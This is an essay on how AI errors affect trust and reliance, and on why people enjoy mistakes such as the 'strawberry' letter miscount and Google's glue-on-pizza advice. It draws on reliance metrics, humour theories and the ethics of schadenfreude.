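# Pleasure in Computer Errors, and How Machine Mistakes Affect Trust and Reliance

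## Machine errors, trust and reliance: the terms and how they are measured

People sometimes respond inconsistently when a computer program answers a question wrongly. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The chatbot wrongly answers two, and she laughs and sends a screenshot to a friend. A minute later she asks it whether she can take two medicines on the same day, and she follows the answer without checking it elsewhere.

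We can ask whether the woman's pleasure in the mistake is justified, and how seeing the mistake affects the way she uses the chatbot afterwards. People who laugh at a machine don't necessarily think less of it or rely on it less. Liking a machine, trusting it and relying on it are different things, so a study that measures one of them has not measured the others. The woman may have liked the chatbot better for its mistake. She acted on its next answer, but she may have done so either expecting it to be right or with no view on whether it was.

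### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will perform well when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever one feels about it. Both terms come from automation research that predates chatbots, and later work on AI still uses the distinction as Lee and See (2004) drew it in *Trust in automation*. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and circumstances then determine whether a person acts on that intention. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, that a person may also have to rely on a system they have little trust in.

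Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, called relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting useful automation "disuse". Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms. If a fault is very rare, most alarms from even a good detector will be false, and people start to ignore them.

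Researchers who study AI advice more often use the terms overreliance and underreliance, which have the advantage of being countable. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, and its rate is the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts. Underreliance is rejecting correct output, and its rate is the share of correct outputs that a person rejects.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They also ask how specific the trust is, meaning whether it attaches to particular functions of a system or to the system as a whole. Specificity matters for chatbots. Suppose a chatbot is right on 95% of questions about geography and 45% of questions about tax, and a user expects it to be right 70% of the time on either. Her expectation matches its average accuracy over an even mix of questions, but it is 25 points too low for geography and 25 points too high for tax. So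 calibrated trust has to rise and fall with the system's accuracy on the task at hand.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system is right on 80 of 100 questions, and two people each see all 100 answers.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Underreliance | Overreliance | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 76 | 14 | 5% | 70% | 82 |
| User B | 48 | 4 | 40% | 20% | 64 |

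The last column assumes that users who reject a wrong answer always find the right one, and that users who reject a right answer always end up with a wrong one. User A keeps 76 right answers and corrects 6 wrong ones, for a total of 82. User B keeps 48 and corrects 16, for a total of 64. User A finishes 18 ahead despite accepting 14 of the 20 errors. User B would have scored 80 by accepting every answer, so more doubt is not in itself better.

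In general, if *a* is the system's accuracy, *u* the underreliance rate and *o* the overreliance rate, the share of final answers that are correct is *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*). At 80% accuracy, one percentage point of underreliance lowers that share four times as much as one point of overreliance, because right answers from the system are four times as common as wrong ones. This ratio changes with accuracy. With a system that is right only 40% of the time, the same rates of underreliance and overreliance would leave A with 56 correct answers and B with 72. With a system that is right 91% of the time, even A would do better by accepting every answer, which would give 91 correct answers instead of about 89.

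A and B are also about equally good at telling good answers from bad ones. Under signal detection theory, a standard way of separating a judge's skill from the judge's readiness to say yes, both users have a skill score of about 1.1. B is just stricter than A about accepting answers, and too strict for a system this accurate.

These results depend heavily on the assumption about what follows a rejection. If both people could answer 70% of the rejected questions correctly on their own, A would end with 83 and B with almost 82, because doubting the system does little harm to someone who can find the answer alone. The calculations also treat all errors as equally serious, though an error about medicines is plainly more serious than one about the spelling of a fruit.

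### Other ways of counting

The two rates cannot distinguish people who followed the AI from people who already held the same opinion. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answers. This lets researchers limit their analysis to cases where the participant initially disagreed with the AI. Ten of the studies follow a 2023 proposal by Schemmer and colleagues to count how often a person who was wrong at first switches to the AI's right answer, and how often a person who was right at first keeps that answer when the AI is wrong.

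The choice can change the result a lot. Suppose User A, before seeing any advice, was right on 10 of the 20 questions that the AI gets wrong, and gave up 4 of those 10 answers after seeing the advice. If only the initially correct answers count, the AI misled A 40% of the time, although A still accepted 14 of the 20 wrong answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports an overreliance rate of 1.7%, which is the share of initially correct human answers that the AI's advice made wrong. Its underreliance rate of 3.9% is the share of opportunities for help that the teams missed. Because of these definitions, neither rate is comparable to the 70% and 5% in the table.

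Trust questionnaires do not show whether people accept a system's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis note that people can express high trust in a system because it agrees with them.

All of these measures are harder to apply to chatbots. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the methods were developed for systems that output a single label, which a person accepts or rejects. A chatbot's answer can be partly right, and it can shape the user's next question, so there is no single moment at which she accepts it. Advice about a career or a relationship also has no set of correct answers to score it against. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, among other things, measuring how far a user's final text departs from her own draft, and planting errors to see how reliance varies with correctness.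 Clean rates still come only from experiments with clear right and wrong answers, which cover only part of what people use chatbots for.

### Jagged capability

AI systems have jagged capability, meaning that they fail at some tasks people find easy and succeed at some people find hard. This makes it harder to calibrate one's trust in them. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of systems that can summarise vast amounts of text and speak dozens of languages, but can fail to count the letters in common words or solve a reworded riddle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that accuracy on mathematics problems can drop significantly when the question includes irrelevant information.

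The word "jagged" has more than one source. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote of a "jagged technological frontier" after a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. A note in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) attributes the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The paper also tests one possible cause of this unevenness. Neural networks trained on a task that depended on a known intermediate calculation learned only a patchy version of that calculation, which explained part of their failures. This is much harder to establish for a large commercial model, because nobody knows exactly which intermediate steps its tasks need.

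Users cannot see where a model's weak spots are. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) describes a model that gives a crisp, correct answer to one prompt and a confident, wrong answer to another that looks nearly the same. High average accuracy does not help a user much if she cannot tell which kind of prompt she has written.

A person's performance on one task usually helps predict their performance on another. Someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly do long division. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that this sort of inference goes badly wrong with AI, because current models lack some of the abilities that people rely on, such as monitoring their own work and correcting course. If that is right, the strawberry blunder gives the woman little reason to think that the medical answer is wrong, just as a brilliant answer about organic chemistry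 would have given her little reason to think it was right.

### Errors in 2026

Anyone could spot the machine errors that became famous in 2024, such as the advice in Google's AI search results to put glue on pizza, but many current errors take expertise to detect. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), fact-checkers at the British charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately. Their typical faults were easy to miss, because they presented an old figure as current or a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as a rule for all of it.

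One of these errors, which the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber describes in *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* (2026), concerned the number of migrants who reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. Google's Gemini took the total of 14,526 up to 1 August, subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals and gave 12,210. The subtraction was correct, but the total included 1 August, so the result covered January to June plus one extra day. Nobody would laugh at this error, and hardly anybody would notice it. Other errors were glaring, such as when DeepSeek's chatbot named Keir Starmer as prime minister in mid-September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

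Errors on simple factual questions also seem to be getting rarer. For a New York Times article that the Miami Herald carried in 2026, the start-up Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches and compared the AI-written summaries with the answers in a standard test. The summaries were accurate 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google had installed a newer model. But they also became harder to check. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* (2026), the linked sources did not support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February. Google says the study has "serious holes".

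There is no single error rate for AI, because the rate depends on the questions and on what counts as an error. Mint's *Trusting AI with your money is subject to market risks* (2026) describes a test of 121 British money questions in which current models scored 43%. Under the test's strict standard, an answer failed if it left out any figure, deadline, rule or warning that a qualified adviser would consider essential. Saturn, the firm behind the test, sells tools to financial advisers and so has an interest in a low score. Still, a layperson cannot see that a warning is missing, and the models' answers rarely included any indication that they might be wrong.

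Ibrahim and colleagues expect errors to become harder to spot, because more capable systems produce more convincing output even when they are wrong. The examples fit this argument, but only a direct comparison, with users trying to catch errors from both years, would show how much harder the errors of 2026 are to spot.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Whether the woman's laugh is justified is a matter for argument. By reasoning, we can work out what would have to be true for her pleasure to be harmless or mean, which we couldn't learn by counting the users who laugh. But we need data to find out how many of those users go on to check the next answer.

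Laboratory experiments can establish causes. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, randomly assigning each participant to see one, three or five failures. Participants then bid to use the tool on new tasks, where each success paid 50 cents. Bids averaged 27 cents after one failure and 21 cents after five. Because participants were assigned at random, the extra failures are the likely cause of the lower bids. However, this control makes the experiments artificial. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used novices, often crowd workers with little at stake, and seven simulated the AI.

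Reliance can also be studied by observing real use. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify 489,283 exchanges from two collections of actual chatbot conversations. When users replied to a claim or recommendation they could have checked, they questioned or disputed it 28.7% of the time. The records show what people typed next, but not what they believed, whether they looked the matter up elsewhere, or what they did in the end. Biswas and Lin also did not test whether the chatbots' answers were correct, so their figure cannot be converted into a rate of overreliance.

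Surveys can reach far more kinds of people than laboratory studies can, and they are the most direct way to learn about attitudes such as trust. But they are a poor guide to reliance. The woman with the screenshot might sincerely tell a pollster that she does not trust chatbots and still rely on them.

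## Why a machine's mistake can be funny or satisfying

People still joke about two machine errors from 2024, the miscounted r's in "strawberry" and Google's advice to put glue on pizza. The details of each case matter because some explanations of why people enjoy such errors depend on who was asking and what they wanted.

### Glue, rocks and strawberries

In mid-May 2024, Google began showing all its American users AI Overviews, short AI-written summaries above the search results. Odd answers soon spread on social media. One suggested mixing "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce" to stop cheese sliding off pizza (Fortune, 2024). Another answer was that geologists recommend eating at least one small rock a day. A reporter who asked about cooking spaghetti faster with gasoline got a "no", followed by a recipe for spicy spaghetti with gasoline in it, according to the BBC's *Glue pizza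 and eat rocks*.

The system's advice about glue and rocks came from existing web pages. The A.V. Club's *Google's AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* traced the rocks to a 2021 headline in The Onion, a satirical newspaper, and the glue to what was apparently a decade-old Reddit comment. The headline of 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* includes the commenter's username and the amount Google was paying Reddit each year.

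Google's blog post *AI Overviews* explained that the feature summarises pages its search engine finds, so its errors usually come from misreading a question or a page, or from a lack of good pages. Hardly any serious pages discussed how many rocks to eat, but a geological software company had republished the Onion article on its website, and the system linked to it. Google also said that practically nobody had asked the question before the screenshots went viral, that some searches seemed aimed at producing errors, and that many of the screenshots were fake. The rock advice was real, as a reporter for Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed by getting it himself.

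Google made more than a dozen changes, such as detecting nonsensical questions and limiting the use of satire and forum posts. It said it found content policy violations on fewer than one in seven million queries with an AI Overview, a figure that counts harmful content but not ordinary wrong answers. The BBC remarked that nobody knew how many searches the system got right, because right answers are less funny to share.

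In August 2024 GPT-4o and Claude, then among the leading models, both said that "strawberry" has two r's, according to *Why AI can't spell 'strawberry'* (2024). The mistake didn't come from a bad source; the usual explanation is tokenisation. Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, and turns each token into numbers. The model doesn't receive the letters one by one, so it can count them only if it has learned how the tokens are spelled. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, doubts this explanation, because "strawberry" is a common word and its tokens should be familiar to any model. But a model may be familiar with a token without having learned its spelling, just as a child can use a word correctly for years without knowing how to spell it.

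Newer models mostly count the r's in "strawberry" correctly, but they still fail on similar questions. In April 2026 the official ChatGPT account announced that ChatGPT could "at long last" count them. When the reporter for TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass...* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, the model found three r's in "strawberry" but only two in "cranberry", which also has three. In *How many r are in strawberry?*, an informal poll by the software company Opper, all four models answered three, including GPT-5.5. In Opper's larger poll, *How many r's in Strawberry?*, three of eleven models answered two. One of them, Meta's older Llama 4 Scout, spelled out the word correctly and then miscounted.

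In May 2026, Google's AI Overviews counted two p's in "Google" and one r in "poop", as Shrivastava reported in *Google AI Overviews draws criticism after failing to spell basic words* (2026). In September, The Poke's *This hilarious video of ChatGPT's struggle to spell 'Seventeen'* (2026) shared a recording that delighted viewers, who quoted ChatGPT as counting "E, that's three" and then "E, that's still three".

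Retesting the glue and rock questions on current systems would show little, because the questions have been famous for more than two years and Google has had good reason to fix its answers.

### What theories of humour predict

One of the oldest explanations of laughter is that we laugh because we feel superior. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) of a "sudden glory" that we feel when we notice a defect in someone else and applaud ourselves by comparison. He thought people with little confidence in their own abilities were most prone to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* traces the idea back to Plato, who held that we laugh at people who think themselves richer, better looking or more virtuous than they are. A chatbot that confidently miscounts is a bit like the people Plato described. If superiority explains the pleasure, people should enjoy errors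 most on tasks they can do easily, and those who feel threatened by AI should laugh hardest.

Francis Hutcheson objected in the eighteenth century that feeling superior isn't enough to make us laugh. He said that dogs and monkeys amuse us when they come close to our own skills, but not when they fall far below them. The same seems true of machines. Nobody laughs at a toaster for being unable to spell, and the chatbot is funnier because it had seemed to be our equal or better. A defender of Hobbes could reply that glory over a toaster would hardly be sudden, but if suddenness matters, the laugh depends on an upset expectation as well as on feeling superior.

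According to incongruity theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the dominant theory of humour today, we are amused when something violates our usual expectations and we enjoy the violation. In experiments by Lambert Deckers (1993), people lifted a series of weights that looked identical. The first several weighed the same, but when people then picked up one that was much heavier or lighter, most of them laughed, although there was nobody to feel superior to. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's error should be funnier after a run of good answers than after a run of bad ones.

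Arthur Schopenhauer's version of the theory fits the famous errors well. He thought that we laugh when we suddenly notice a mismatch between a thing and the concept someone has applied to it. In one of his examples, prison guards let a convict join their card game, catch him cheating and throw him out. They apply a sensible rule about bad company and forget that he is a prisoner. Similarly, glue does stop things from sliding, but it doesn't belong in food. When Llama 4 Scout spelled out "strawberry" and then counted two r's, readers could see the right answer next to the wrong one. Schopenhauer thought we enjoy seeing someone's reasoning proved wrong by what is in front of us because reason is a "strict, untiring, troublesome governess", and some users may feel the same way about chatbots.

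Incongruity theory also explains why nobody would laugh at Gemini's small-boats total, which was off by a day. People have to notice an error before they can find it incongruous.

Incongruous things can also frighten or disgust us. Aristotle limited the comic to mistakes that are "not painful or destructive", and the psychologists Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren built a similar condition into their theory in *Benign Violations* (2010). They argue that people laugh when something seems wrong and harmless at the same time. In one experiment, participants read about a church that raffled off a large SUV to attract members. Churchgoers and non-churchgoers both tended to think this was wrong, but non-churchgoers were more likely to find it funny, presumably because they cared less about the church.

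If McGraw and Warren are right, the glue advice is funny because readers assume nobody will follow it, and it would stop being funny if a child did. Some of the fake screenshots that Google complained about showed dangerous advice on smoking in pregnancy and on depression. These should cause more alarm than amusement, even though the glue advice is just as wrong. McGraw, Warren and colleagues later found in *Too Close for Comfort, or Too Far to Care?* (2012) that severe misfortunes are funnier from a distance and small mishaps are funnier close up. So the glue advice should be funniest in a stranger's screenshot, while a miscount should be funniest when it happens to you.

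Some of the pleasure may be relief. Herbert Spencer and Sigmund Freud described laughter as a release of nervous energy that the mind had summoned and no longer needed, an explanation that almost no scholar now uses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. John Dewey compared a laugh to a sigh of relief that marks the end of a period of suspense. His account depends less on the old physiology, and it matches what journalists wrote about the spelling errors. According to *Why AI can't spell 'strawberry'*, "we all rejoice in relief" that there may still be time before AI takes over. Two years later, The Poke introduced the "seventeen" video as a sign that the AI apocalypse might take a while.

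If relief is part of the pleasure, the people who worry most about AI should enjoy its blunders most. Neither article measured anyone's worry, though, and the commenters The Poke quotes are mostly joking. A blunder is also little reason for reassurance, because AI can fail at easy tasks and still do well at hard ones.

Henri Bergson argued in *Laughter* (1900) that people become funny when they behave as rigidly as machines. In one of his examples, customs officers went to help the passengers of a steamer wrecked near Dieppe and began by asking them whether they had anything to declare. Shrivastava describes a similar case from Google Search. People who looked up the word "disregard" got what looked like a dictionary entry but read "Understood. Let me know whenever you have a new prompt or question!" The system had apparently treated the word as an instruction.

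Unlike Bergson's usual examples, chatbots really are machines. In a footnote to *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, Sarkar (2025) suggests that the idea still applies, because an AI system is otherwise lifelike and a stupid answer reveals the mechanism. If so, the machine's manner should matter a great deal, and a patient, friendly explanation of why "strawberry" has two r's should be much funnier than a bare "2" on a calculator's display. One viewer of the "seventeen" video did call ChatGPT's condescending tone "literally perfect".

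The strawberry miscount fits all of these explanations, so it can't help us choose between them, but other cases might. Suppose a chatbot unexpectedly wrote a superb limerick about tax law. This would be incongruous and harmless, but it would make nobody feel superior and would hardly reassure anyone worried about AI. If people laughed at it as much as at the miscount, that would count against superiority and relief as the main causes. An experimenter could also keep the error the same and vary how chatty the system is, or whether someone acts on the answer.

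Incongruity theory might fit any result. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* (2022) raises the objection that "incongruity" is broad enough to apply to any joke after the fact. We may also be wrong to look for a single correct theory, since the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theories may describe different aspects of humour. Levinson (1998), in *Humour*, denies that mirth is identical with any of the elements these theories identify, or with any combination of them. He says that something is funny if grasping it gives appropriate people a pleasure of the kind that leads to laughter. This may well be true, but we can't use it to predict which chatbot errors people will enjoy.

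### Schadenfreude when nobody suffers

People can enjoy a machine's failure without finding it funny. A translator who has lost work to AI might feel grim satisfaction when an AI system mistranslates a contract. This looks like schadenfreude, pleasure at another's misfortune.

Wang, Lilienfeld and Rochat distinguish three forms of schadenfreude in *Schadenfreude Deconstructed and Reconstructed* (2019), a review of the psychological research. In the aggression form, people such as football fans enjoy harm to a rival group because it supports their own group's standing. In the rivalry form, people enjoy a competitor's setback because it makes them look better by comparison. In the justice form, people are pleased when someone, such as a hypocrite whose lies come out, gets what they deserve.

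Experiments suggest that deservingness matters. In a 2002 study by Feather and Sherman, participants read about a student whose earlier good marks were either deserved or undeserved, and who then failed. Their pleasure at the failure was more closely linked to resentment of undeserved success than to envy. People also tend to feel less pleasure when a misfortune is severe. In *Reflecting on Schadenfreude* (2016), Berndsen and Feather found that people who had expressed schadenfreude felt less of it after learning that the misfortune had serious consequences.

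Provocation has the opposite effect, at least in some people. Tania Singer and colleagues (2006) had volunteers play a money game with actors who played either fairly or unfairly, then scanned the volunteers' brains while the actors received painful shocks. When an unfair player was in pain, male volunteers showed less of the brain response associated with empathy and more activity in areas associated with reward. The reward-related activity was stronger in men who reported a greater desire for revenge.

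In Singer's experiment the provoker visibly suffered, but a chatbot shows no pain when it miscounts. ChatGPT did admit its mistake about "cranberry" when the TechRadar reporter questioned it, but few people would take this for distress. The offender's understanding may also matter. Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt (2011) let people punish a partner who had treated them unfairly, and found that revenge satisfied them when the partner showed that he understood why he was being punished. A chatbot can say that it understands, but an angry user may not believe it.

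Of the pleasures people take in another's failure, pleasure at a rival's failure applies most easily when no one suffers, because it only requires a comparison. If clients see that a machine has botched the translation of a contract, the human translator's standing improves whether or not the machine suffers. Sarkar quotes a 2024 column from the business magazine Inc. that advised employers not to fire "Steve from accounts" just yet, since Steve can count the r's in "strawberry".

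A machine's mistake can satisfy a sense of justice if someone deserves the embarrassment. A company that oversold its chatbot is a better candidate than the chatbot itself, and the company can lose money and reputation. Some evidence suggests that people were laughing at Google. 404 Media described the company's AI search as destructive and depressing, and counted the glue advice among the "bright spots". When AI Overviews miscounted the letters in the company's name, users "mocked the tech giant", according to Financial Express' *Why Google's AI cannot spell 'Google'*.

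But the company isn't always the target. In the comments that The Poke collected on the "seventeen" video, hardly anyone mentions OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The commenters joke that once AI gets a body, it will kill the man who filmed the video, or carve "Seventen" on his gravestone. They pretend that the machine can feel humiliated and hold a grudge, which gives them an imaginary victim in place of a real one. Another commenter wrote that ChatGPT "can't count but nailed the humanity". This sounds more like affection than schadenfreude, and is closer to the pratfall effect, in which a competent person becomes more likeable after a small blunder.

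To find out why people enjoy these errors, researchers could show everyone the same one, telling half the participants that it came from a rich company that had boasted about its product and the other half that it came from unpaid volunteers. The second group should enjoy the error much less if the pleasure is mainly schadenfreude at the company's expense, but the difference should be small if it is mainly amusement at the incongruity.

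### Sarkar's argument that people want the wrong answer

Advait Sarkar, a researcher who studies how people use computers, points out that users often go looking for errors. For example, people ask Google how many rocks to eat because they have heard about the wrong answer and want to see it for themselves or show it to others, not because they need to know. They are disappointed if Google has since fixed the problem and the system replies that people should not eat rocks.

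Sarkar concludes that the stupid answer is in a sense the correct one. He distinguishes "superficial" correctness, the ordinary kind, from "discursive" correctness, which an answer has when it gives the asker what they wanted for a conversation. At first, a silly answer is discursively correct only for individuals who hope for one. Once enough people ask a question for fun, he says, we can assume by default that anyone who asks it wants to join in the joke. The system then has to get the answer wrong reliably for the joke to keep working.

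Sarkar contrasts this with three common defences of the machine. One is that tokenisation makes letter counting an unfair question. Another is that the answer is right in some other context, as when models said 9.11 is higher than 9.9, which is true of software versions. The last is that the machine only repeated bad sources. He thinks all three assume the user wanted a true answer, and end up blaming the user for asking badly.

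Everyone who shares the glue answer knows that it is absurd, but the joke depends on imagining that someone might have asked sincerely and believed the answer. So the people sharing it invent a naive user together. Sarkar compares this to a theatre audience that agrees to treat the events on stage as real. He speculates that the sharers must also see a little of themselves in the naive user. Otherwise, he says, the joke would turn into cruel mockery of people who can't tell truth from nonsense.

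Sarkar also asks what people gain by sharing these answers. They get attention, and websites get clicks. People may also be reassuring one another that, in his words, "We're safe. We're in control." Someone who posts the latest blunder also shows that she keeps up with AI and can laugh about it.

Sarkar developed his argument in the second half of 2024. He calls his paper a humanistic essay, and it contains no measurements. Its appendix is a selection of examples, so it can't show how common any of these motives are. Parts of the argument have outside support. Google said that practically nobody asked about eating rocks before the answer became famous, although Google had an interest in saying so. The reactions to the "seventeen" video also fit his idea that people share errors to feel safe.

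The claim that askers already know the answer is more plausible for the rocks and strawberry questions than for the glue one. Keeping cheese on a pizza is a real problem, and the first person to get the glue answer may have wanted a solution. The imagined naive user matters more to the humor of the glue and rocks answers than to that of the strawberry answer. People can laugh at a machine that counts two r's in "strawberry" without imagining that anyone was fooled, because the incongruity alone would make it funny. Researchers could test this part of the argument by asking people who share such errors what they have in mind.

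An answer also isn't "correct" just because the asker hoped for it. Suppose a journalist hopes a minister will lie in an interview because it would make a good story. If he lies, she gets what she wanted, but his statement is still false. Similarly, the rock advice may be exactly what the asker hoped for and still be an error. The difference matters because a search engine often can't distinguish a joker from a child typing the same words. Sarkar accepts that people can be misled when they don't share the background of the joke or when the mistake is subtle, but he leaves these cases for later work. His argument therefore doesn't cover errors like the small-boats total, which users are more likely to believe than to share.

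Sarkar advises researchers, who often open papers and talks with these examples, to stop presenting stupid answers as evidence that AI fails. In his view, the jokes take up space that could go to real harms, and they make the serious examples beside them look frivolous. Researchers also have more systematic ways to find failures, such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Finally, he thinks the answers aren't failures, because they give the people asking for them what they want.

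We can reject the last reason, which depends on the stretched sense of "correct", and still accept most of the advice. Viral errors are a poor sample because people chose them for being funny, some of the screenshots were fake, and nobody counted the right answers. But a ban would go too far, because a silly question can lead to a proper test. When users replaced "strawberry" with "cranberry", they learned that ChatGPT's success on the famous word did not carry over to a similar one. If a researcher asked the same question about a thousand words chosen in advance and reported every answer, the results would be good evidence of how well ChatGPT counts letters.

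## Arguments for and against taking pleasure in a machine's mistake

When the woman with the screenshot laughed at the chatbot for finding two r's in "strawberry", she could have been pleased for at least four reasons. She may have enjoyed the mistake itself. She may have been pleased with herself for noticing it. She may have found it comforting that a machine makes mistakes too. Or she may have heard the company boast about its product and been glad to see it proved wrong.

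People can feel all of these pleasures at once, and they can't always tell which one made them laugh. But an argument that justifies one may not justify another. For example, if the woman is proud of spotting the error, it matters how hard it was to spot, but that doesn't affect whether the error is funny.

### Fitting, moral and useful emotions

We can also mean different things by calling her pleasure justified. In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguished between an emotion that is morally right to feel and one that fits its object. As Yao (2023) explains in *The good fit*, they treat fit in an emotion as the counterpart of truth in a belief. Fear fits fearsome things, and amusement fits funny things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, to call something funny is to endorse amusement at it,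 not to report or predict that people will be amused. So even if 90% of people laughed at the advice to put glue on pizza, the other 10% could still argue that it isn't funny.

In an interview with Scarantino (2016), *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*, D'Arms gave the example of a cutting joke about your friend. You may think that a good friend would be angry rather than amused. If you conclude from this that the joke isn't funny, you commit the moralistic fallacy, because your loyalty has no bearing on how funny the joke is. D'Arms also described a person who laughs sincerely at the boss's joke and later realises that it was weak. The amusement was useful because it pleased the boss, but it didn't fit the joke.

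We can ask separately whether pleasure in a machine's mistake is fitting, morally acceptable and useful. If laughing at chatbots made people careless, that would be a reason to laugh less, but the "strawberry" answer would be just as funny.

Yao accepts that an emotion isn't made inaccurate by a moral rule against it or by its bad consequences. But she argues that some moral criticisms of an emotion are also criticisms of its accuracy, because people can't come to feel the right way without seeing and caring about the right things. Suppose a man is amused when a chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone with depression. On Yao's view, we could say he has missed something about the situation because he cares too little about that person. His amusement would then be inaccurate as well as a moral failing.

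D'Arms and Jacobson deny that a virtuous person's feelings determine whether an emotion is fitting. They imagine a brave warrior in a battle that his side must not lose. It is best if he feels no fear, even though the battle is fearsome, so virtue requires him to lack a fitting emotion. According to a review of their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they likewise think that virtuous people may not be amused by some racist or sexist jokes that are funny. This dispute hardly matters for the "strawberry" error, where there is no victim to care too little about, but it matters when an error hurts someone.

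### When nobody gets hurt

The simplest defence of taking pleasure in a machine's mistake is that the mistake is funny. When a system that can discuss organic chemistry miscounts the letters in a common word, the error is incongruous and harms nobody. If amusement is a fitting response to harmless incongruity, it is fitting here. This argument defends only pleasure at the error itself, and it doesn't depend on whether laughing does any good.

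However, whether amusement fits does depend on the error being harmless. The philosophical paper *Beyond a Joke* argues that people can be amused by something only if they judge it to be benign, a condition much like McGraw and Warren's. This is a claim about when people are amused, and someone who wrongly assumes that nobody followed the glue advice will meet the condition. But if judging something harmless is part of being amused by it, this person's amusement includes a mistake and so doesn't fit. We could then say, without committing the moralistic fallacy, that harm makes an error less funny. Someone who sides with D'Arms and Jacobson could reply that the glue advice would be just as absurd after an accident, and that we would only have become unwilling to laugh at it.

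Taking pleasure in the miscount is acceptable on either view. For the glue advice, that depends on whether anyone acted on it, which the people who shared the screenshots could not know.

Another defence is that the usual objection to schadenfreude assumes that someone suffers. Arthur Schopenhauer called glee at another's misfortune "an infallible sign of a thoroughly bad heart", as quoted in Persuasion's *Is It Wicked to Feel Glee Because the President Is Sick?* Portmann, in *On the problem of Schadenfreude*, notes that philosophers and Christian writers have mostly condemned pleasure caused by another person's suffering, although he defends one form of it. If chatbots can't suffer, this objection doesn't apply to enjoying a chatbot's failure.

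This defence assumes that present chatbots don't suffer, which most people would grant, though it is hard to prove. But feeling schadenfreude means seeing an event as a misfortune for someone. If nothing can go badly for the chatbot, schadenfreude towards it is misplaced, like gloating over a captured chess piece. The pleasure might instead be aimed at the company or at the engineers who have to fix the problem. It could then be fitting, but those people might suffer from the failure, so a milder form of the moral objection would apply.

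A critic could also say that the badness of the heart lies in wanting someone to suffer, whether or not anyone does. A user who believed that a chatbot felt humiliated, and enjoyed its humiliation, would have the fault that Schopenhauer described even if the chatbot felt nothing. But the commenters who joked that ChatGPT would take revenge for the "seventeen" video seem only to have been pretending that it had feelings.

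### Fallible machines and failed boasts

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing considered an objection from mathematical logic to the idea that machines can think. Results proved by Kurt Gödel and others imply that any given digital computer will answer some questions wrongly or not at all. Turing admitted that people feel superior when they know that a machine's answer must be wrong. But he replied that we give wrong answers too often ourselves to be justified in being very pleased about it. He added that each triumph is over one particular machine, and that nobody could triumph over all machines at once.

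Turing's reply counts against feeling superior, but it allows a friendlier pleasure. Since we make mistakes too, we might enjoy having company. There seems to be nothing morally wrong with this, but whether the pleasure is fitting depends on how similar the machine's mistakes are to ours. A tired person might miscount the r's in a long paragraph, but hardly anyone who can solve hard mathematics problems would miscount them in a ten-letter word, so a machine that does this isn't fallible in the way we are.

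The difference affects how useful the friendly feeling is. If the woman thinks of the chatbot as a clever friend who sometimes slips, she may check its long calculations and accept its short answers. But when capability is jagged, a question's length or its difficulty for a person is a poor guide to whether the chatbot will get it wrong. Someone could reply that she may feel fond of the chatbot without drawing conclusions about where it fails. Researchers would have to measure liking and reliance in the same people to find out.

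Taking pleasure in the failure of an inflated claim is fitting only if someone made the claim and the error refuted it. When ChatGPT miscounted the r's in "cranberry", for example, the error refuted the claim that it could now count letters. Readers might naturally have inferred that claim from the announcement that ChatGPT could count the r's in "strawberry", but the announcement itself was, strictly speaking, still true. A miscount doesn't refute even a boastful claim that a model is excellent at mathematics or chemistry, because a system with uneven abilities can be excellent at these and still miscount.

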